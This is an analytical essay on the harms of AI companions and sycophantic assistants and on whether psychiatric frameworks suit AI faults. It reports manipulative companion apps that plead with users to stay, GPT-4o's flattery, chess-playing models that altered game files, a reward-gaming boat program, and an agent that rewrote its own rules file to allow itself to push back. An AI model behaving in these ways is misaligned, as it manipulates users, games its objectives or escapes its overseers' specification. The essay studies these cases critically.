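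Knox and colleagues hold that a companion harms a user if she is worse off than she would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is close to the test for misfunction. Suppose a woman says good night to her companion at eleven, and it replies that it will be lonely without her. She stays for another hour and is tired at work. Knox and colleagues compare this design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. A companion that wished her good night would have kept her company just as well and let her sleep.

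Some users may like being missed because it makes the companion seem more like a real friend. A designer could satisfy them by having the companion say it enjoyed the conversation but not ask them to stay. Tamagotchis, small electronic pets of the 1990s, provide a precedent for happier endings. Children were upset when their pets died of neglect, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved away, so the child could stop playing without feeling that she had killed her pet.

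### When users stop relying on their own judgement

People can also depend on an assistant to decide what to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating, sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

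A Claude model classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read them. In a test, its ratings on a four-level scale were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough for rough estimates but not for exact rates.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

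A rate per conversation can make a problem look rarer than it is for each user. If the risk were spread evenly, someone who had three conversations a day would have more than a 50% chance of at least one severe case in a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because severe cases are likely to be concentrated among fewer people, but Sharma and colleagues did not follow individual users, so they could not calculate it.

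Most of these conversations showed only a potential for harm. In 0.048 per cent of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Several regretted sending a message that Claude wrote, and one said, "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never return to say so.

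The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that were not really theirs, and these users often expressed regret. So users seem to rate harmful conversations lower only when they notice the harm. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

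Training on such ratings could therefore make an assistant more likely to weaken its users' judgement. But when Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's own scoring model to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts, the share of answers that could weaken a user's judgement did not change substantially. Training an assistant to score well on a model like this would not encourage the problem much or prevent it.

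Taking someone else's advice is often sensible, as when a patient follows her doctor's. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and count deference as a problem only if it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. Dependence is harder to judge when the user has nobody else to ask. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Reddit users quoted by Noshin and colleagues thought isolated people were the most likely to become addicted to ChatGPT's validation. These people may also have the most to lose if the assistant is taken away, so the relevant alternative for them is a better assistant, not a sudden end to the conversation.

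### Three makers

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sell companion apps that behave identically. When a user says good night, the app often pleads with her to stay. Many users lose sleep, and some want to quit but feel too guilty.

Alder did not foresee that its app would plead with users to stay. It trained the app on users' ratings, and users rated emotional replies highly. Birch noticed the pleading during tests but released its app anyway, because most testers were happy and fixing it would have delayed the launch by a month. Cedar instructed its app to plead because people who stay longer are more likely to renew their subscriptions.

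A tired user has the same reason to avoid all three apps, and each company could have made an equally good companion that let her go to bed. The apps therefore misfunction to the same degree. Cedar's motive does not make its app any less faulty, just as an oven without a heat shield is no less faulty if the company left the shield out on purpose.

The companies themselves deserve different criticism. Alder was careless if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem; otherwise it was unlucky. Users' guilt about leaving Replika is now well documented, so a company that launched a similar app today could hardly claim to be surprised by it. A real company can also fall between Alder and Birch, as OpenAI did in April 2025, when it was studying emotional reliance but not yet testing for it before a release.

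Birch could defend itself if the pleading were inseparable from something valuable. If isolated users took comfort in a companion that seemed to miss them, and no gentler version comforted them as much, Birch might be justified in selling the app with a clear warning. But then the app would probably not misfunction, because there would be no comparable alternative. In the example, Birch had an alternative and passed it up only to save a month.

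Making money from people who can't stop using a product isn't always wrong. Insulin manufacturers do it, and they aren't wrong to sell insulin, because they meet a need that diabetes created. Cedar creates the need itself and then charges people for meeting it. People suing OpenAI accuse it of something similar, though courts have yet to decide whether they are right.

Cedar's purpose would be wrong even if its plan failed. Suppose the pleas were so clumsy that users ignored them and went to bed. The app would do them no harm, and they would have no complaint about how it worked, but Cedar would still have tried to exploit them. Alder's app is defective even though Alder has no bad purpose. When Cedar's plan succeeds, its app is defective and its purpose is wrong.

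The makers' purposes also affect how the apps will change. If users complain, Alder will probably remove the pleas, and Birch may do so once the launch is over. Cedar has a reason to rewrite them so that users don't notice. An inspector who tested only the current versions would find no difference between the apps, but a customer who expected to use one for years would have good reason to prefer Alder's.

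## How far does the comparison with disease hold for AI systems?

Some researchers would say that an assistant that flatters people has a disorder. They may mean only that medicine offers a good way to sort and record faults in AI systems. A stronger claim is that language models carry out some of the same processes as a depressed or anxious person. People who talk about "AI psychosis" usually mean an illness in the user.

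### Manuals, examinations and case reports

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) lists 32 dysfunctions of AI systems in a format modelled on psychiatric manuals. Each has a Latin name, an English name, typical signs and a suspected cause. For example, inventing facts is *Confabulatio Simulata*, and refusing harmless requests out of excessive caution is Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome. To count as a pathology, a pattern of behaviour must persist, depart from "normative or intended operation", and significantly impair the system's function, reliability or alignment.

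In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) proposes a discipline in which engineers would move from signs to tests, diagnosis and treatment, as doctors do with patients. Jeong distinguishes a model's "Core", which is its weights, from the "Shells" around it, such as its instructions and the conversation so far. Jeong calls changing the instructions "Shell Therapy". Editing a few weights resembles a targeted drug, and retraining the whole model resembles chemotherapy, because it affects everything. Jeong says the treatment part is still entirely theoretical.

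*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) presents 20 case reports. Each has 13 sections, which cover the model and its instructions, what prompted the investigation, the findings, the diagnosis, other possible diagnoses, the treatment, and the model's own account of its behaviour. In one case, an AI agent received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days, never asked what any of them meant, and got 54 per cent of them right. Jeong diagnoses Clarification Aversion Syndrome and attributes it to training that penalises signs of uncertainty. After someone added a rule about when to ask questions, the agent had no work to redo for ten days. Jeong gives the evidence the lowest of four grades because the agent reported these figures itself.

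### Diagnosing a flatterer

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model praise users and agree with them more than the facts warranted, probably because training had given too much weight to users' immediate approval. A diagnosis of this behavior is useful if it adds information to that description.

The nearest entry in Watson and Hessami's manual is Parasitic Hyperempathy, in which a system puts a user's comfort before accuracy or success at the task. They suggest that training rewarded "niceness" too much and that more balanced rewards would help. Their suggestion is sensible, but a plain description of the behaviour already implies it. The name could also mislead, since "parasitic" suggests the model lives off someone and "hyperempathy" suggests it feels too much for them. Watson and Hessami's real-life example is Bing's chatbot, which expressed exaggerated emotional attachment to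 users in 2023. That is quite different from telling someone that a bad business plan is promising, so a developer who heard only the label would not know which behaviour to look for.

*Model Medicine* calls sycophancy a "behavioral pathology". The phrase adds little, but under the paper's method an engineer would check whether the flattery comes from the weights, the instructions or the conversation. If a shop has told a candid assistant to be positive about every customer's ideas, it can delete that instruction instead of paying to retrain the assistant. If the weights are the source, a new instruction may only hide the problem. When one of its models became sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI first changed the instructions and then restored the older weights.

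M-CARE includes the GPT-4o update among its cases. Jeong places it among seven conditions in which training for approval seems to have taught a model to avoid something raters dislike, such as asking a question, disagreeing, admitting doubt or abandoning a hopeless task. This grouping adds to a plain description of the update because it suggests that a model that has begun to flatter people may also have begun to sound too certain, a possibility its developers could test. But Jeong admits that four of the conditions, all seen in the agent that never asked questions, may be aspects of a single condition.

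### What medicine does well

In the seventeenth century, the physician Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by their timing. Malaria and typhoid can both cause a fever that comes and goes, but they need different treatments, so later doctors classified diseases by cause. Jeong wants AI developers to classify malfunctions by cause too. Two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions require it to answer every question. A developer who knew only how often each model invented facts could easily fix the wrong thing.

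Doctors also accept that a patient can have several conditions at once. The café answer might reflect both flattery and a poor grasp of how many customers a village can provide, and nobody has to decide which was the real problem. Jeong allows one case to belong to several categories, and Watson and Hessami expect one dysfunction to lead to another.

Cases would be easier to compare if every report recorded the model version, the instructions and the source of the evidence. People described the GPT-4o update as sycophancy, reward hacking or an alignment failure, often without saying how they had tested it. Case reports can also help identify a new disease, as when doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of unusual infections in previously healthy young men. The evidence in M-CARE is much weaker. Eight of its 20 cases come from one agent's reports about itself, only one is a controlled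 experiment, and no independent group has replicated any of them.

Standard terms are useful only if people apply them the same way. Watson and Hessami gave 12 colleagues descriptions of 20 incidents and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, people chose the most popular answer 83.8 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy, because each diagnosis came with a short explanation and some descriptions hinted at the answer. People can also agree on a label when there is no condition to diagnose. One of the incidents involved an engineer who founded a church to worship AI, and no AI system had done anything.

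Watson and Hessami's list of 32 dysfunctions should also be shorter. Their definition excludes simple bugs, yet the list includes the leaking of data between users' sessions, which they attribute to an "implementation bug". Diagnosing the leak as a dysfunction would probably slow an engineer's search for the bug.

### Can a model be depressed?

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) claim that something in a model resembles a human disorder. A manual can borrow psychiatric words without making that claim. They rely on the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms keep one another going. For example, someone feels guilty after a colleague criticises her. Guilt lowers her mood, low mood makes her hopeless, and hopelessness makes the guilt worse, even after she has forgotten the criticism.

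Lee and colleagues studied 12 language models. In each, they identified patterns of internal activity that matched 12 symptoms of depression or mania, and artificially strengthened one pattern at a time. The model answered the same 30 questions in 50 successive rounds, and the researchers strengthened the pattern only during the first 25. When the model answered a question, it could see only its answers to the other 29 from the round before.

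Strengthening one depressive pattern tended to activate the others, and many of them stayed active after the researchers stopped. In another test, telling the models to respond in a normal, neutral way worked less well when several patterns were active than when only one was. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but they also showed a greater difference between the two cases.

The first result may have a simpler explanation, because by round 26 the model was reading 29 gloomy answers, and a program trained to continue text tends to follow gloomy answers with another one. Lee and colleagues reply that a model that was only keeping its text consistent should resist the instruction more when one pattern is active, because the text is then more uniform. Most of the smallest models behaved that way, but larger ones did the opposite. They add that a process learned from human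 writing could still resemble a human one. They concede that they did not cleanly rule out every alternative, and say their results are not evidence that models suffer or have clinical disorders. The researchers also induced these states deliberately, so the study does not show that a model would become "depressed" in ordinary use.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, set out what it would take to show that a state in a machine corresponds to a human psychiatric process:

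- Researchers compare the machine with an identical copy that did not go through whatever produced the state.
- They exclude explanations that involve no process shared with people, above all that the model is extrapolating from its training text.
- The results match one theory of the human process and conflict with rival theories.

The second requirement is the hardest for a language model. In an earlier study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after reading a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three responded that they were unfamiliar with the study, but predicted the rise and the fall. GPT-4 may have given the answers that its training text made likely. The questionnaire therefore cannot establish that GPT-4 had a state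 like anxiety, though the predictions do not rule it out.

None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber examined met all three requirements. Two AI models rated the studies and no person checked the ratings, so the details warrant some caution. The network study seems to meet the first requirement fairly well, because the researchers could compare each model with and without the strengthened pattern. It meets the third less well, because it did not test the network theory against another theory of depression.

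Even a study that met every requirement would identify a process rather than a disorder. Schulz and Scheuber point out that, by Wakefield's definition, a disorder harms the person who has it, and they leave open whether a machine can be harmed. Flattery can be explained without this research, since training can reward it whether or not anything inside the model resembles what happens in a human flatterer.

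### When the user falls ill

People use "AI psychosis" loosely for delusions or mania that begin or get worse during long conversations with a chatbot. The term is not a recognised diagnosis, and it sounds as if the AI were the patient.

Watson and Hessami have a related entry, Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome, in which an AI system and a user reinforce a shared delusion. Their example is Chail, a man who thought the chatbot Sarai was an angel. Sarai flattered him over many messages and encouraged him when he described a plan for an attack. Chail could have had a delusion under any theory of disease. It is much less clear that Sarai believed anything, since a program that agreed with everything its user wrote would have produced similar replies.

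It seems better to treat the chatbot as a possible cause of the user's illness, as doctors would treat a drug. Schulz and Scheuber describe how doctors learned that amphetamines can cause psychosis. In 1958, Connell reported on 42 patients who had taken amphetamines and whose symptoms looked exactly like those of paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later gave high doses to volunteers, who became psychotic within hours or days and recovered within days of stopping. Psychiatric manuals still use persistence to help distinguish drug-induced psychosis from an independent disorder, which is more likely if the psychosis continues long after the drug has worn off.

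Similar evidence about chatbots would be hard to get. No ethics committee would let researchers try to make volunteers delusional. Someone who is already becoming ill may spend more time with a chatbot, and if he stops using it when he enters hospital, his recovery could be due to the treatment. Individual cases are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how many of the users would have become ill anyway. If a chatbot did cause a psychosis, the user would have the disease, not the chatbot, just as amphetamine psychosis is a disease of the person who took the drug.

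### Who is ill, and by what standard?

When flattery costs the café owner her savings, the assistant loses nothing. This is a serious obstacle to calling flattery a disorder of the assistant on Wakefield's account, which requires a disorder to harm whoever has it. Harm to users does not meet that requirement, just as the harm Mary Mallon caused by infecting other people with typhoid did not make her own symptomless infection a disorder.

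Boorse's definition of disease does not require harm, so someone who believes in AI diseases could adopt his theory instead. But he judges health by what is typical of a species, and the closest thing assistants have to a species is the set of versions that companies choose to release. By that standard, mild flattery would count as healthy because it was typical of assistants in 2025, and an unusually candid assistant might count as ill.

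*Model Medicine* opens with the case of an agent whose personality and rules were set out in a file. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of the changes itself. For example, it deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. It then asked whether this was "growth or drift". Jeong presents this as a question that existing frameworks cannot answer. A medical examination could not answer it either unless somebody had first said what the agent was supposed to be like.

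Watson and Hessami's standard of "normative or intended operation" has a similar problem. If the standard is what the maker intended, Alder's companion app has a pathology and Cedar's identical app is healthy, because only Cedar intended the pleading. An ethical norm could count against both apps, but then the diagnosis adds nothing to the complaint that the apps treat people badly.

The comparison with disease is also hard to apply when a system was trained on badly chosen rewards. One of the incidents in Watson and Hessami's test involves a program that learned to race a boat in a computer game. It circled three buoys endlessly, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the course. The three possible diagnoses were that it was too nice, that it had invented its own goals, and that it was pursuing the opposite of its goals. None of them fits, because the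 program did what its rewards favoured, and its designers had chosen those rewards badly. If training takes the place of natural selection in Wakefield's theory, the boat program is healthy, and so is an assistant whose training favoured flattery.

Autoimmune disease, the comparison used in M-CARE, fits this kind of case better, because the immune system works but attacks the wrong target. M-CARE applies the comparison to some models that were told to win at chess and altered the game's files instead of playing better moves. However, doctors can recognise the wrong target because they know that the immune system is supposed to protect the body, whereas the right target for the chess models depends on what the person giving the instruction meant.

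### Treatment or redesign

A developer who corrects an assistant often decides how candid or encouraging it should be, whereas a doctor who treats a failing heart does not decide what hearts are for. The developer's decision affects everyone who uses the assistant. The company can also replace the model with last month's version, or rewrite the specification so that the same behaviour no longer counts as a fault, and a doctor can do nothing similar for a patient.

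Jeong's controlled experiment shows how easily a choice can look like an illness. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Without instructions on how to play, they cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds. Jeong then told one copy, "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive", and the other to defend carefully and never lose. Cooperation fell to about 20 per cent. Jeong calls this Shell-Induced Behavioral Override and classifies it as a pathology.

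But the aggressive copy won six games out of ten, up from one. Anyone who wanted it to win would say the instruction had worked. Jeong objects that the two players earned fewer points between them. That is a good reason to write a different instruction, but not a reason to think either copy was ill.

Describing an AI system's behavior as a disease can also make a company's decision sound like bad luck. "ChatGPT developed a sycophancy disorder" leaves out that OpenAI released an update that flattered people. Jeong partly avoids this by calling the episode iatrogenic, the medical word for harm that treatment causes. But the word implies that OpenAI was treating a sick model. Jeong says that the treatment made the disease worse, but also that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update. If that is right, there was no disease to treat, and OpenAI was simply trying to make its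 product more appealing.

Calling something a disease does not necessarily excuse whoever caused it. A factory owner who exposes workers to asbestos is responsible for the lung disease that follows. In that case, though, the workers have the disease, and the owner's responsibility does not depend on finding a disease in the factory.

### The reply that the likeness is only structural

Watson and Hessami say their psychiatric terms are analogies and do not imply that AI systems are conscious or suffer. They considered other models, including the fault trees engineers use to trace a breakdown to its causes, but chose psychiatry because it deals with lasting patterns of behaviour in complex systems and connects diagnosis with treatment.

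Jeong responds to the charge of treating machines like people by arguing that medicine and AI face the same kind of problem. A doctor cannot see a patient's liver, so she looks for signs such as yellow skin, asks about symptoms, orders tests, and compares the results with known diseases. An engineer has to work in a similar way to find out why a model invents facts, because she cannot see the cause directly. On this view, the comparison rests on the structure of the problem and does not require the model to be alive.

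These replies deal well with the worry about consciousness, but they don't show that a fault in an AI system is a disease. A car mechanic can't see inside a running engine either. She listens to the noise, reads the fault codes, and checks the belt before she replaces anything expensive. She can also keep careful records and allow for two faults at once, and none of this requires her to think of the car as ill.

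Medicine is a better comparison than car repair in one respect. Doctors are used to working on bodies that nobody designed or fully understands, and developers are in a somewhat similar position with a trained network. This is a good reason to borrow methods from medicine, such as ruling out other causes and grading the evidence. Developers can use these methods and still describe a fault in ordinary terms, such as flattery, instead of giving it the name of a disease.

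### Mismatch, addictive products and bad advice

Comparisons other than disease may suit these cases better. An assistant's flattery might be a mismatch, an addictive feature, or something like bad advice from a professional.

| | Disease in the assistant | Mismatch | Addictive product | Bad professional advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can every part be working? | Not for Boorse or Wakefield | Yes | Yes | Yes |
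| Who suffers the harm? | For Wakefield, whoever has the disease | Whoever has the mismatched trait | The user | The client |
| Can a single answer be enough? | No, the pattern has to persist | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Does it point to someone responsible? | Not usually | Not usually | Yes, the maker | Yes, the adviser |

Flattery would be a mismatch if training favoured it in a setting unlike the one where people use the assistant. Suppose raters spent a few seconds on each answer and nothing depended on their choices. Flattering them could do little damage, but the same habit could do a great deal when the café owner used the assistant to decide whether to sign a lease. The comparison is weaker if training relied on clicks from users like her, because the assistant then learned to flatter in the same setting where it later did harm.

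The mismatched trait might instead belong to the user. People usually learn to trust agreement by dealing with friends and colleagues, whose agreement is some evidence that a plan is good because they sometimes disagree. An assistant that agrees with nearly everything prompts the same trust without giving the same evidence. This is a conjecture about why flattery works, but it would explain why the harm falls on the user even though nothing is wrong with her.

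The comparison with addictive products fits companion apps best. A user wants one more message now and regrets it in the morning, the harm grows with use, and the maker may profit from that use. The comparison also suggests practical remedies, such as time limits and a ban on pleading with users. These would not have helped the café owner, who asked about her plan only once. The comparison also does not fit the bookkeeper who has an assistant write her French letters every week, because she does not want to stop.

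Bad professional advice is the closest comparison for the café answer. Suppose an accountant knows that the village is too small for a café but calls the plan promising because clients like to hear that. He is healthy and can do the sums. His client enjoys the meeting and may recommend him to friends. She still has a complaint, because she came for a judgement she could not make herself, and his job was to give her an honest one. The comparison also covers a tutor who does a pupil's homework, but not a widower who wants company in the evening, since he isn't asking for advice.

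An assistant differs from the accountant in two ways. Nobody at the company read the café owner's plan and decided to mislead her, so her complaint has to be about how the company trained and tested the assistant. Copies of one model may also give similar advice to millions of people, whereas a bad accountant misleads only his own clients.
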